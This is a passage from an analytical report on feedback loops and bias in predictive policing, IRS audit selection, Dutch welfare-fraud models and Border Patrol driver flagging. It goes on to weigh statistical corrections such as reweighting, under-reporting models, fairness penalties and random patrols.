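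The officer may also prefer to catch members of one group. In Hübert and Little's main example, an officer with correct beliefs divides his time between A and B in the ratio $r_t r_p$. Here $r_p$ is the true ratio of the groups' crime rates, and $r_t$ is the officer's relative taste for catching members of A. To see what partial neglect adds, suppose for simplicity that he overestimates the ratio of crime rates by a factor of $(w_A/w_B)^s$, where *s* is 0 if he corrects fully for his time and 1 if he doesn't correct at all. For any *s* below 1, his time settles at

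$$\frac{w_A}{w_B} = (r_t r_p)^{1/(1-s)}$$

If the groups offend equally and the officer has a 10% preference for catching members of A, full correction gives a split of 1.1 to one. With *s* at 0.9, the split is about 2.6 to one, and most of the disparity comes from a sincere but false belief that group A commits more crime. Hübert and Little add that one officer's prejudice can mislead unprejudiced colleagues because officers share crime data. The theory applies to offences that police discover and much less to murder, which almost always enters the records.

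González, De Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Mislearning from Selected Crime Data*, tested whether experienced officers make this mistake. They recruited 182 captains in Colombia's national police, who usually command a station and assign its patrols. In each round, a captain saw the number of reported crimes in two fictitious neighbourhoods and the share of crimes that residents reported, then chose the neighbourhood with more crime. Captains received $5 if one of their answers, picked at random, was correct. In an example from the team's earlier draft, *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (2025), one neighbourhood has 120 reports at a 75% reporting rate and the other has 100 at 50%. The first therefore had 160 crimes and the second had 200, so the correct answer is the neighbourhood with fewer reports.

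When the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, the captains chose correctly 77% of the time. When differing reporting rates meant that the neighbourhood with less crime had more reports, they were right only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. Offered one extra piece of information of their choice, 36% did not ask for the reporting rate. The task was easier than real police work, where commanders aren't given the exact reporting rate for each neighbourhood.

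A program that ranked neighbourhoods by raw reports would be wrong in every comparison where differences in reporting rates reversed the true order, and right in all the others. On these figures, it would do better than the captains unless such reversals occurred in more than about 36% of comparisons. Neither is clearly better, and in a city with very uneven reporting, the captains' inconsistency would help them.

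González and colleagues also built a feedback loop into the last six rounds for some of the captains. Whenever a captain predicted more crime in one of the two cities, that city's reporting rate rose by 15 percentage points in the next round. True crime followed the same distribution in both cities, so the same city should have had more crime in all six rounds only about 3% of the time.

| Reporting rates | Captains who chose the same city all six times |
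|---|---|
| Same on average, no feedback | 5.5% |
| Higher in one city, no feedback | 20.6% |
| Higher in one city, with feedback | 37% |

The evidence for the effect of feedback is only suggestive (p = 0.065). The effect of unequal reporting is clearer. In the first six rounds, before any feedback, captains were 20 percentage points more likely to predict more crime in the city with higher reporting rates (p = 0.006).

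The experiment matches the first of two in *Selection Neglect in Policing Decisions* (2025), an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of planned trials. The plan had 15 rounds in this part of the experiment instead of 12, and feedback was also meant to lower the reporting rate in the city an officer did not choose. In the second experiment, officers were to estimate a city's average crime over many rounds and then decide where to send patrols, which would produce more complete data from the places they chose. That is closer to a real patrol loop, but the registry lists no results from it.

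Some captains also received advice from an algorithm that corrected for reporting rates, but on average the advice did not make them more accurate. Captains who had neglected reporting rates in earlier rounds rejected the advice in nearly 70% of the cases where the correction mattered. They rejected it only about 20% of the time when the algorithm made the same mistake they did. A department could therefore buy software that corrects its records and still patrol much as before, because the officers who most need the correction are the least likely to accept it.

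### How to detect a loop in deployment

A direct test would temporarily add patrols in some places and see whether the effects last. Researchers could take several hundred boxes that rank just below the cut-off for patrols and send officers to a random half of them for three months. The department would then go back to following the forecasts everywhere. If the chosen boxes kept getting more patrols and more recorded offences than the others, the added patrols would have started a loop. If the two groups became alike again, any loop would be too weak to sustain the skew.

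The test would have to follow the boxes for at least two years. PredPol used a year of records in Los Angeles, so offences that officers discovered during the extra patrols would raise a box's forecast for up to a year afterwards. A lasting loop would show only if the difference between the groups remained after those records had dropped out. If each box averaged ten discovered offences in the second year and the loop added one more, about 165 boxes in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the counts varied only by chance.

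The department would also have to log patrols, separate incidents that police discovered from those that the public reported, and survey residents about crime, as any attempt to measure the feedback loop requires.

To compare software with human judgment, researchers could apply the same push in districts where commanders choose patrols without a forecast. The method whose patrols took longer to return to normal would have the stronger feedback loop. To test a list of people, researchers could leave off a random half of those eligible and recalculate everyone's score a year or two later. Chicago's police department was unwilling to assign people to its list at random, so Saunders and colleagues had to use a matched comparison.

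## Whether the same loop appears in audits, benefit checks and border stops

Tax offices, welfare departments and border agencies also use records of past checks to decide whom to check next. The feedback loop critics describe would appear there only if an agency found violations mainly where it looked and trained its next model on what it found. Checking a sample of people chosen without the model could show whether the records had drifted from the true pattern of violations.

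These agencies usually keep a record of checks that find nothing, which gives them an advantage over patrols. Suppose a welfare office has 1,000 clients in each of two groups, and 10% of each group break the rules. It investigates 200 people in group A and 100 in group B, and finds 20 and 10 violations. A model trained only on the people investigated estimates a rate of 10% in both groups, so the extra checks on A don't skew its results. If the office instead counts everyone it didn't investigate as compliant, the model estimates 2% in A and 1% in B, and will direct more investigators to A. Whether unequal checking creates a loop therefore depends partly on how the office builds its training data. Even the better method provides no information about kinds of people the office never checks.

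### Who gets audited in the United States

The best evidence comes from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the 780,000 or so audits that followed. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood:

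$$\Pr(B \mid F,S,G) \propto \Pr(F \mid B)\,\Pr(S \mid B)\,\Pr(G \mid B)\,\Pr(B)$$

Here *B* is race, *F* and *S* are the two names and *G* is the census block group. The formula assumes that names and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race, which is not quite true. But the formula worked reasonably well for about 2.5 million taxpayers in North Carolina, where voter records include self-reported race.

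The researchers calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first divides each taxpayer between the groups, counting someone with a 70% probability of being Black as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This understates the gap if, among people with the same estimated probability, the IRS audits those who are Black more often. The second fits a straight line to audit rates against the probability and compares the line's values at 0% and 100%. This overstates the gap if people with a higher probability face more audits whatever their race, perhaps because names and neighbourhoods also reflect income. Both conditions held in the North Carolina data, so the true gap should lie between the two results.

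By the first method, the estimated IRS audit rate was 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else. By the second, the rates were 1.71% and 0.36%. Black taxpayers were therefore audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

Black taxpayers who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and middle incomes, were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely as other claimants to be audited. Elzayn and colleagues attribute 70% to 73% of the overall audit gap to this difference, though other reasonable ways of dividing up the gap give 32% to 83%. An automated system chooses most audits of EITC claimants without using race, so deliberate discrimination by staff is an unlikely explanation.

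### What the audits look for

The IRS also audits a random sample of taxpayers, and it checked 71,878 returns from 2010 to 2014 this way, almost line by line. Elzayn and colleagues treated the EITC claimants in this sample as a small population whose errors were already known. They simulated several ways of choosing 1.45% of claimants for audit, roughly the real rate.

| How returns were ranked | Audit rate, Black / non-Black claimants | Average underpaid tax per selected return |
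|---|---|---|
| By the IRS in practice | 3.00% / 1.04% | Not simulated |
| Actual underpaid tax from all errors | 0.74% / 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Predicted underpaid tax from all errors | 0.45% / 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Actual overclaimed credits | 2.31% / 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% / 1.09% | $5,952 |

*Underpaid tax includes refunds that were too large. Audit rates use the first method of estimating race.*

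Changing the target reversed the gap. Black claimants more often claimed a child who did not meet the rules, and could lose a large credit as a result. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that lower marriage rates contribute, because someone who lives with an unmarried partner generally cannot claim the partner's child. The largest underpayments came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and these people were disproportionately non-Black. Hiding income can lead to a larger underpayment than wrongly claiming a child, because the credit has a maximum value and hidden income does not.

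The main IRS system for choosing EITC audits targets wrongly claimed credits. These audits are cheap because the IRS can usually do them by post. An audit of an EITC return cost about $23 on average, or about $370 if the return had substantial business income. Targeting all underpaid tax instead would raise the cost of EITC audits nearly tenfold at the same audit rate, but the simulations suggest that the additional tax found would far exceed the added cost. The IRS would still need staff with the right training, so it would probably have to do fewer audits in the short term.

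The choice of target doesn't explain the whole gap. Even if the IRS knew exactly who had overclaimed credits, auditing the largest overclaims would leave a gap of 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.0 in practice. Errors in prediction probably account for much of the remainder. For example, the birth records that the IRS uses to check family relationships lacked the father's details for 54% of children claimed by Black taxpayers and 37% of those claimed by others. Without those details, it is harder to confirm that a man is the child's father, even if his claim is correct.

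### What random audits show about feedback

The simulated model that predicted overclaimed credits was trained only on random audits, so earlier targeting could not have skewed which cases it was trained on. It still produced a racial gap of 1.75 percentage points, nearly as large as the real one. Most of the real gap could therefore exist without any feedback loop. This doesn't rule out feedback in the IRS's own system, whose details are confidential.

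The history of the gap also fits persistence better than amplification. Elzayn and colleagues found comparable disparities in 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018. A runaway loop should have widened the gap over those years, unless it moved very slowly or other changes hid its effect.

The IRS can audit tax returns at random and require taxpayers to support the specific claims they made. Police have no comparable way to find out every offence that a random sample of people committed in the past year, so Lum and Isaac had to estimate drug use in Oakland from a national health survey.

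Random audits also miss some underreporting. According to the US Government Accountability Office, the IRS nearly doubled its estimate of tax lost to individual underreporting in 2014–2016, from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, to allow for what examiners had not detected. Elzayn and colleagues expect missed underreporting to matter less for EITC claimants, because the known detection problems are concentrated among people with high incomes. The IRS is now testing AI to choose returns for its research audits. If the new method gives some returns no chance of selection because past audits found little wrong with similar ones, the sample will lose much of its value as an independent check.

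### A possible loop through unanswered letters

Results from targeted audits fed into later selection. According to GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), the IRS used a scoring model from 2009 to 2024 that was trained on past audits to predict which returns were likely to end in a "change". The model ranked returns that other rules had flagged, and the IRS audited them from the top down until it reached its planned number. This resembles PredPol's list of 20 boxes, except that the model tried to predict the result of an audit instead of a count of past violations.

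The skew could enter through taxpayers who did not answer the IRS's letters. If someone doesn't respond to a pre-refund audit, the IRS withholds the refund and records a change, even if the claim was correct. Non-response ended 25% to 36% of the audits chosen by the main EITC system between 2017 and 2022. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond. People on low incomes may also miss letters because they move often, or struggle to supply the right documents.

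Suppose that 60% of the flagged returns in each of two groups contain an error, and the IRS records a change for all of them. Among people with correct returns, 30% in group A and 10% in group B do not answer the audit notice, and the IRS records a change for them too. It therefore records a change in 72% of audits in A and 64% in B. A model trained on these results will rate returns like those in A as better targets, although the error rate is the same in both groups. Recording unsuccessful audits doesn't solve this problem, because some of the audits recorded as successful changed a correct return.

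The IRS also uses past results, including response rates, to plan how many audits of each type to do. GAO warned that this could lead the agency to select returns whose filers tend not to respond instead of returns with confirmed errors. Officials said that in recent years their main aim in planning had been to maximise the money protected or recovered. That may not reduce the risk much, since a refund withheld from someone who did not reply presumably counts as money protected.

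The IRS gave GAO two reasons to doubt that the effect is large. Earlier research had found few eligible people among those who failed to respond, and the agency's own estimates suggested that non-response exaggerated errors about as much for Black taxpayers as for others. GAO identifies a way a loop could form, but no one has shown that successive models moved audits further towards Black taxpayers. Many of the rules that flag returns before scoring had not changed since 2001, and fixed rules can preserve a skew for decades but can't increase it by adapting to new data.

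### What the IRS did next

In a letter to Congress, IRS commissioner Werfel (2023) wrote that the agency's internal work had validated the study's general results and that the number of EITC audits was a major cause of the disparity. The agency promised to do fewer of these audits and changed how its risk scores used information about where children live.

The IRS division that handles most EITC audits started 86,521 of them in 2024, down 53% from 183,607 in 2023, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA). If the IRS had made the same percentage cut from 2014 levels without changing how it chose returns, the gap in audit rates between Black and other claimants would have fallen from about 2.0 percentage points to 0.9. Black claimants would still have been audited at nearly three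 times the rate of others.

Reducing that ratio requires a different way of choosing returns. The IRS introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and planned two pilots. One uses machine learning to find returns that wrongly claim credits. The other looks for overstated business expenses, partly to test Elzayn and colleagues' argument about the target. An advisory letter to the Treasury Department (2024) describes another change, which lets the IRS choose the most productive cases as the filing season goes on, because late filers differ from early ones.

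When TIGTA reported in May 2025, the IRS had no results from these efforts and had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. In tests, the new scoring model found a change more often than the old one. But it also selected many people who did not respond or sent insufficient documents, so GAO warned that it might still be biased. GAO had asked the IRS to calculate its success rate with and without these cases. In its January 2025 updates, GAO still listed that recommendation and its five others as open.

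### Welfare checks in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Dutch welfare models provide clearer evidence of biased selection than of feedback. Rotterdam trained an algorithm on past investigations of welfare recipients and used it to rank others for checks. Journalists published a reconstruction of the model in 2023. Lighthouse Reports writes in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that its investigation found the algorithm ranked people partly by their clothing and fluency in Dutch, and targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds.

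Those findings are serious whether or not the model also produced a loop. Clothing is weak evidence of fraud, and a language score can stand in for migrant background even if the model has no data on ethnicity. But, like the evaluation of Chicago's list, a reconstruction of one version of the model can't show how that version's selections affected a later one.

Unequal investigation alone would not necessarily have raised migrants' scores. If officials had investigated them on weaker grounds, more of those investigations should have found nothing, and a model trained on the outcomes might have lowered their scores. Scores could rise instead if investigators searched some people's files more thoroughly, or more often treated an honest mistake as fraud when the recipient spoke little Dutch. The model would then learn from differences in how officials investigated people as well as in what those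 people had done.

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model that assessed people applying for benefits. The city wanted it to treat groups more fairly while reducing the number of investigations. According to the city's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, Smart Check used 15 data points to label an application as worth investigating or not, and an employee then reviewed the result. The model had learned from historical data which features were associated with applications that needed further investigation. Its training data therefore depended on earlier officials' decisions, even though the design left out many of the characteristics that had caused concern in Rotterdam.

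One critic of the plan was Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised Amsterdam for almost two years. He was astonished to learn that the city wanted to assess every welfare application with an algorithm (Braun, Geiger and Guo, *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*, 2025).

Before Amsterdam piloted its welfare model, tests found bias against people with a migrant background, and the developers adjusted the training data to reduce it. When the city tried the model on real applications from April to July 2023, bias reappeared in the opposite direction, and the model performed worse than it had in development. Investigations increased, although the model was meant to reduce them. The city abandoned the project, as Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports.

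The pilot could not have shown a long-term loop, because the city ended it before training a new version on Smart Check's selections. Employees investigated the applications that the model flagged, so the city could count false alarms. But it could not tell how many problem applications the model had missed, or whether the model missed more in some groups than in others. Adjusting the training data can even out the number of people flagged, but it adds no information about people whom nobody investigated.

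### Drivers flagged by the US Border Patrol

Less is known about the Border Patrol than about the other cases. The agency, part of US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), uses an algorithm to look for suspicious journeys, according to an Associated Press (AP) investigation carried by PBS as *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious' travel patterns* (2025). Cameras record the licence plates of passing cars, and the algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. The programme has led to stops, searches and some arrests.

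The San Antonio Observer's *Border Patrol's Roadway Surveillance Flags Ordinary Trips As ‘Suspicious' And Triggers Detentions*, a summary of AP's findings, reports that the system's inputs include how often drivers approach the border and how quickly they return. The system began as a tool against smuggling near the border but now covers traffic far inland, around cities such as Chicago and Detroit.

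CBP can also search cameras it doesn't own. OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025) reports that the agency had access to plate data from other law enforcement agencies and private companies. 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* reports that records from three police departments showed CBP regularly searching more than 80,000 cameras run by Flock, a private supplier. One of the departments said it had not understood it was sharing its data with CBP. Flock then paused its federal pilot programmes.

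In 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* revealed that Border Patrol units also study people's financial activity and send tips to local police, who then stop people not suspected of any particular crime. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* describes a stop in Montana that May. A Border Patrol analyst had reported that Kyle Olson's finances showed patterns associated with drug dealing, and had also looked at his past arrests. A highway patrol officer stopped Olson, officially for an obstructed licence plate. Police charged him with driving under the influence and later with possessing marijuana with intent to distribute.

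The cameras record every passing car, so the travel data depend on where the cameras are but not on whom officers stop. But drugs and other contraband turn up mainly when officers search a vehicle. If CBP trained its algorithm on seizure counts without accounting for the number of stops, it could set off Harcourt's ratchet. If people write the algorithm's rules and never revise them in response to seizures, there is no such loop, though the rules could still select innocent people.

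CBP has not said which of these is closer to the truth. It declined to tell 404 Media what financial activity it monitors or whether it obtains warrants, and said it does not discuss its analytical methods, data sources or targeting criteria. After AP's report, Senator Edward Markey wrote to the agency to ask for details of the programme and to object that officers stop flagged drivers on a pretext.

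The pretexts could also make the programme harder to evaluate. If police record only an obstructed plate as the reason for a stop, a researcher can't tell from the record that an algorithm prompted it. Fruitless stops would be especially hard to count. The Daily Beast, retelling AP's cases, describes how deputies held Alek Schott, a Houston man, at the roadside for more than an hour after an overnight work trip, searched his car and found nothing illegal. Border Patrol agents and Texas deputies also shared tips in group chats that they often set to delete messages automatically. Unless CBP keeps a separate record that links each flag to the result of the stop, it can't calculate how often the algorithm is right.

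Analysts may create another loop. The analyst in Olson's Montana case looked at his earlier arrests, so an arrest that follows a tip could make the same person look more suspicious at the next review. Chicago's list of high-risk people could have created a similar loop. But the Montana case doesn't show that a previous tip had caused any of Olson's earlier arrests.

### The cases compared

Nobody has documented a complete feedback loop in any of these programmes. The evidence for one is strongest in tax, where a model learned from past audits, but the random audits show that most of the racial gap could arise without feedback. In Rotterdam and Amsterdam, there is evidence of biased selection, but feedback hasn't been tested. For the Border Patrol, it isn't even possible to estimate how often the flags are wrong.

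| Programme | Does it find violations only where it looks? | Do its findings train the next model? | Is there an independent sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tax credit audits | Mostly, though automatic checks catch some errors without an audit | Past audits trained the model used from 2009 to 2024; the effect of its own selections on later models is unknown | Yes, the random audits |
| Rotterdam welfare checks | Mostly | Past investigations trained the model; no evidence shows that it learned from its own selections | Not established |
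| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Mostly | Historical cases trained the model; the city stopped before it could learn from its own selections | None that measured missed cases in the pilot |
| Border Patrol flags | Mostly, for contraband in vehicles | Unknown | None made public |

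## Whether to correct the data, restrict it or stop using it

An agency with skewed records can correct them, leave out the least reliable ones, or stop using them to decide whom to check. Statistical corrections work best against the feedback loop itself, less well against uneven reporting, and almost not at all against officers who treat groups differently.

### Filtering out the effect of patrols

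The best-developed correction is a filter that Ensign and colleagues designed for their urn model. Before retraining the forecast, the department discards a larger share of the incidents police discover in areas they visit more often. In the model, an officer who discovers an incident draws a second ball from the urn and adds the new record only if that ball belongs to the other area.

Suppose two areas have equal crime, police make 90% of their visits to A, and one visit in ten turns up an offence.

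| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 900 | 100 |
| Discovered incidents | 90 | 10 |
| Chance that the filter keeps a record | 10% | 90% |
| Records kept | 9 | 9 |
| Weight per record, if the department weights instead | 1.11 | 10 |
| Weighted count | 100 | 100 |

The raw records suggest that A has nine times as much crime as B, and the filtered ones show no difference. This works for any split of patrols. If A receives a share *x* of the visits and the crime rates are $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, the department keeps on average

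$$x(1-x)\,\lambda_A \ \text{ records per visit from A,} \qquad (1-x)\,x\,\lambda_B \ \text{ from B}$$

The factor $x(1-x)$ is the same for both, so the kept records have the same ratio as the crime rates.

The last two rows of the table show inverse-probability weighting, which weights each record in inverse proportion to its chance of being observed. Horvitz and Thompson introduced the method in 1952 for surveys that sample some people more heavily than others, and Ensign and colleagues describe their filter as a variant of it. The filter keeps only 18 of the 100 records here and would keep only two in 100 at a 99/1 split, so learning is slowest where the skew is worst. Weighting keeps every record, but B's weighted count of 100 is still based on ten incidents and would typically vary by about 32 by chance alone.

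Weighting also extends more easily to a real city. If three areas with equal crime receive 60%, 30% and 10% of the visits, the second-ball rule keeps records in the ratio 24 to 21 to 9, when the numbers should be equal. Weights based on the share of visits give equal counts for any number of areas. Ensign and colleagues expect their approach to generalise, but warn of technical difficulties when each area has a tiny chance of a visit.

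A department can apply the filter without access to the forecasting software, because it changes only the input data. Ensign and colleagues tested this on PredPol's algorithm with the same pairs of Oakland areas as before. The filtered forecasts were noisy but fluctuated around the correct shares of patrols, whereas the unfiltered ones had not settled at those shares. The filter also appeared to work when the data included residents' reports and the researchers corrected only the discovered incidents. In all these runs, however, simulated officers discovered drug use at its assumed true rate, as the filter requires.

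### Where the filter fails

The filter should apply only to incidents that patrols discovered. Plainfield's data don't separate these from incidents that the public reported, so filtering would throw away nine out of ten burglary victims' reports from area A.

Any correction must also use the visits officers actually made. Suppose the forecast assigns 90% of patrols to area A and the rest to area B, but officers, using their own judgment, make only 70% of their visits to A. Of 100 discovered incidents, 70 come from A and 30 from B. A filter based on the forecast keeps 10% of A's incidents and 90% of B's, which leaves seven and 27, so B appears to have almost four times as much crime as A. Using patrol logs would prevent this error, but no correction can supply data from a place that officers never visit.

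The filter fails more seriously when officers record offences at different rates. Suppose crime is equal in A and B, but officers write up 80% of the offences they see in A and 40% of those in B, where they more often give a warning. The filter removes the effect of the number of visits but not the difference in recording, so the forecast settles permanently at two-thirds of patrols for A. If the two groups live in the same area, the filter does not correct the difference between them, because it gives all records from that area the same weight.

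Correcting for this would require knowing what share of each group's offences officers detect and record, which nobody can calculate from police data alone. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may stop working once discovered and reported incidents no longer reflect actual crime. The filter is therefore a good remedy for a feedback loop, but a department could use it, show that the loop had gone, and still send patrols to the wrong places.

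### Estimating the crimes that nobody reported

Victims' reports need a different correction, because their skew doesn't depend on patrols. Wu and Frias-Martinez (2024), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models*, built a neural network with two branches. One predicts the true number of crimes *y* in a census tract from past recorded crime and mobile-phone data on people's movements. The other estimates the share of crimes that reach the records, π, from census figures such as poverty and unemployment. The network learns by matching the product of the two to recorded crime:

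$$z = y \times \pi$$

When it makes a forecast, it uses only *y*.

They trained the model on seven months of 2020 data from Baltimore, Minneapolis, Austin and Chicago, and tested its next-day forecasts on the remaining five months. In each city, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian residents with white residents on four measures of fairness, such as how often the model wrongly flagged the tracts where each group lived, for a total of 48 comparisons per type of crime. The gap between groups was more than 5% smaller than in the same network without the reporting branch in 69% of the comparisons for property crime and 85% for violent crime.

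Accuracy mostly fell. The table reports it as an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged tracts that had a crime with the share of tracts with a crime that were flagged. A perfect forecast scores 1.

| City | Property crime, without / with correction | Violent crime, without / with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 0.405 / 0.386 | 0.410 / 0.366 |
| Minneapolis | 0.543 / 0.444 | 0.331 / 0.287 |
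| Austin | 0.576 / 0.559 | 0.201 / 0.151 |
| Chicago | 0.362 / 0.362 | 0.286 / 0.215 |

Wu and Frias-Martinez point out that a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a worse forecast. The test counts only recorded crimes, so a model that correctly flags a tract with many unreported crimes scores lower. But the same problem affects the fairness results, because two of the four measures count errors against recorded crime and a third compares the forecast directly with recorded crime.

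A more basic difficulty is that ten recorded crimes could mean 20 crimes of which victims reported half, or 40 of which they reported a quarter, and both fit the data equally well. The network can separate the two only under the assumption that poverty and the other census figures affect reporting, while past crime and people's movements affect crime. If poverty is also associated with more crime, the reporting branch may treat some of that difference as a difference in reporting, and the forecast will omit it. Research on US victims also gives little support for using poverty as a reliable predictor of reporting.

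Wu and Frias-Martinez found that correcting for under-reporting lowered the share of minority residents in flagged tracts. If people in poor neighbourhoods report less, the correction should raise the forecasts there, and in the cities they studied that would often mean flagging more tracts with many Black or Hispanic residents. The lower share may be a fairer outcome, but it isn't what we would expect if the correction were recovering missing crimes in poor areas.

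Another model used only past crime, with no phone data and no correction. The corrected model was about as accurate as this one, and had a smaller gap in only 58% of the property-crime comparisons and 54% of the violent-crime ones. Leaving out the phone data would have achieved much of the same improvement more simply.

### Why surveys cannot fill the gap

Correcting forecasts with victim surveys can still leave errors, although the surveys seem a better source for π because they measure reporting directly. In Bogotá, Akpinar and colleagues had reporting rates for every district, but many hot spots were still in the wrong squares after they rescaled the forecasts. One reason is chance. Suppose two squares in a district each have ten burglaries and victims report 13% of them. One square could easily produce no reports and the other three. Dividing by 0.13 gives estimates of zero and 23 burglaries,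 so the correction scales up random variation along with the reported crime.

Avoiding this requires a rate for each square, which Akpinar and colleagues consider impossible to obtain in practice. The required sample sizes support their view. The survey had 10,000 respondents, or about 525 per district, which gave a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points for each district. Achieving the same precision in each of the city's roughly 880 one-kilometre squares would take about 460,000 respondents. For 150-metre boxes, the size PredPol used in Los Angeles, it would take about 20 million, while the surveyed city has eight million people.

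Another problem is that surveys classify victims by where they live, but adding a question about where the crime happened would easily fix this. Surveys are still useful for checking whether whole districts receive too many or too few patrols, even if a department doesn't use them to correct the data for individual blocks.

### Evening out the patrols

Instead of repairing the data, a developer can constrain the forecast. Mohler and colleagues did this in their test on Indianapolis by adding a penalty for unequal patrols. Their model chooses its parameters to maximise

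$$\log L - \chi F, \qquad F = \sum_{m>m'} (p_m - p_{m'})^2$$

Here $\log L$ measures how well the model fits recorded crime, and $p_m$ is the amount of patrol per resident of racial group *m* in the 50 top-ranked cells. *F* is zero when every group receives the same amount per resident, and χ sets how much accuracy the model may lose in exchange for equality.

The penalty made patrol levels nearly even across white, Black and Hispanic residents, as Mohler and colleagues intended, except that Black and Hispanic residents still received 20% to 35% more patrol for aggravated assault and burglary. It also made the model much less accurate. Mohler and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of crimes inside the flagged cells, adjusted for area so that random patrols score 1. The model scored 30% to 250% higher without the penalty than with it, though it still scored from 6 to over 15 with the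 penalty.

Whether the loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on why the patrols were unequal. If biased arrests inflated the records in minority neighbourhoods, some of the lost accuracy was never real. The researchers say their unconstrained model is preferable if residents there were victims of crime more often.

The method also requires data on the racial make-up of each neighbourhood, data that PredPol had advertised not using. The method does not stop feedback either, because a forecast can give every group the same amount of patrol and still send officers back to the same few blocks within each group's neighbourhoods.

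An equal split on the first day may not last. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for examining this before deployment. The tool simulates a system and its surroundings many times under different assumptions, then uses regression to find which assumptions most affect long-term fairness. For policing, the researchers adapted the Bogotá simulation so that police discovered 80% to 100% of incidents in hot spots and 20% to 50% elsewhere.

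Across 105 combinations of settings, the average gap in over-policing between districts rose from 0.7% at the start to 21.5% at the end. The discovery rate outside hot spots explained 69% of the variation in how much unfairness grew, and the rate inside them explained about 5%. This is partly because She and colleagues varied the outside rate over a wider range, but the outside rate still had almost three times as much effect per percentage point. More discovery outside hot spots reduced unfairness, while more discovery inside them increased it.

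She and her colleagues infer that police should place some officers outside the predicted hot spots. In their simulations, the settings that kept districts most equal also led to fewer discovered incidents overall, and the last small gain in fairness greatly reduced discoveries. They did not check the simulation against a real deployment, and it leaves out deterrence, so its percentages are not forecasts for any city. It is more useful for deciding what a department should measure, particularly how many incidents it discovers outside its hot spots, the figure that mattered most in these runs.

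### Leaving out discretionary offences

A department can avoid much of the correction problem by leaving records of drug possession, disorder and traffic offences out of its forecasts. These records depend most on patrols, and excluding them doesn't require an estimate of how much crime actually occurs.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues took this approach in Pittsburgh, where they forecast only serious violence. The main drawback is a shortage of data. The city had 1,461 such crimes in the trial year, about one for every five of its roughly 7,200 grid cells. They therefore also trained a neural network on other types of crime and 911 calls to get useful forecasts of temporary hot spots. This is a reasonable solution, but a department that adds inputs has to check that they don't reintroduce discretionary offences.

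Leaving out drug offences also has a drawback for residents. People who live beside an open drug market may want police to deal with it, but a forecast limited to burglary and violence won't identify the area unless those crimes cluster there too. The department could still respond to residents' calls about dealing without using past drug arrests to decide where to patrol.

Keeping drug crime out of the forecast still leaves officers free to arrest people for possession once they reach a hot spot. It also doesn't correct for differences between groups in how often crime is reported. Four agencies used PredPol to forecast drug crime even though the vendor advised against it, so a vendor's advice isn't enough to enforce the restriction.

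### Sending some patrols at random

Random patrols would supply evidence from places the forecast ignores. If a department assigned, say, 10% of its patrols by lottery, every place would have a known chance of a visit, and inverse-probability weighting would work everywhere. The department would have to apply that weighting, because simply mixing the random patrols' results into its other records would limit the skew without removing it.

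In Pittsburgh, a patrol lottery would probably reveal little about individual blocks. Officers made about 24,000 patrols of the treated hot spots in a year. If a tenth of these were spread at random over the city, they would reach each cell once every three years on average, which is far too seldom to train a block-level forecast. Each of the city's six police zones would get about 400 visits a year, enough to compare the zones if officers found offences reasonably often.

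In Pittsburgh, officers on these patrols almost never made an arrest. A department that patrols this way would learn almost nothing from visiting streets at random, but it also has little feedback from officer-discovered crime to correct. Where officers stop and search people aggressively, random patrols would produce more data by exposing more people to searches just because their street was picked at random. In either case, random patrols would reveal much less than random tax audits do.

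Patrolling at random also means losing some protection. The comparison hot spots in Pittsburgh had about 13 times as much serious violence as an average cell, so most random visits would go to places with little to prevent. The trial gives a rough idea of how much protection is lost with a milder form of spreading. Temporary hot spots covered 9.0% of the city's area over the year and chronic ones 1.8%, and the two types were planned to get equal patrol time. Patrols were associated with five fewer crimes in the temporary hot spots and 19 fewer in the chronic ones. These numbers are small, but the difference is in the expected direction.

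Using a lottery to decide which places close to the cut-off get patrols would cost less and could also test for a lasting feedback loop. But it wouldn't provide data on the rest of the city, which would still need an occasional wider sample.

### Recording why each record exists

Most of these measures depend on information that many departments don't keep. A department would have to record the source of each incident, the time officers spent in each place, whether a forecast had sent them there, and the number of visits and searches that found nothing.

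Trackers could supply the patrol times, but the reason for a stop has to come from the officer, which makes it easier to falsify. An officer who follows a tip from an algorithm can record a pretext instead, as in the Border Patrol cases, and a department under pressure to look fair has a motive to classify incidents its officers discovered as responses to calls. An auditor could check a sample of the records against body-camera footage and emergency-call records.

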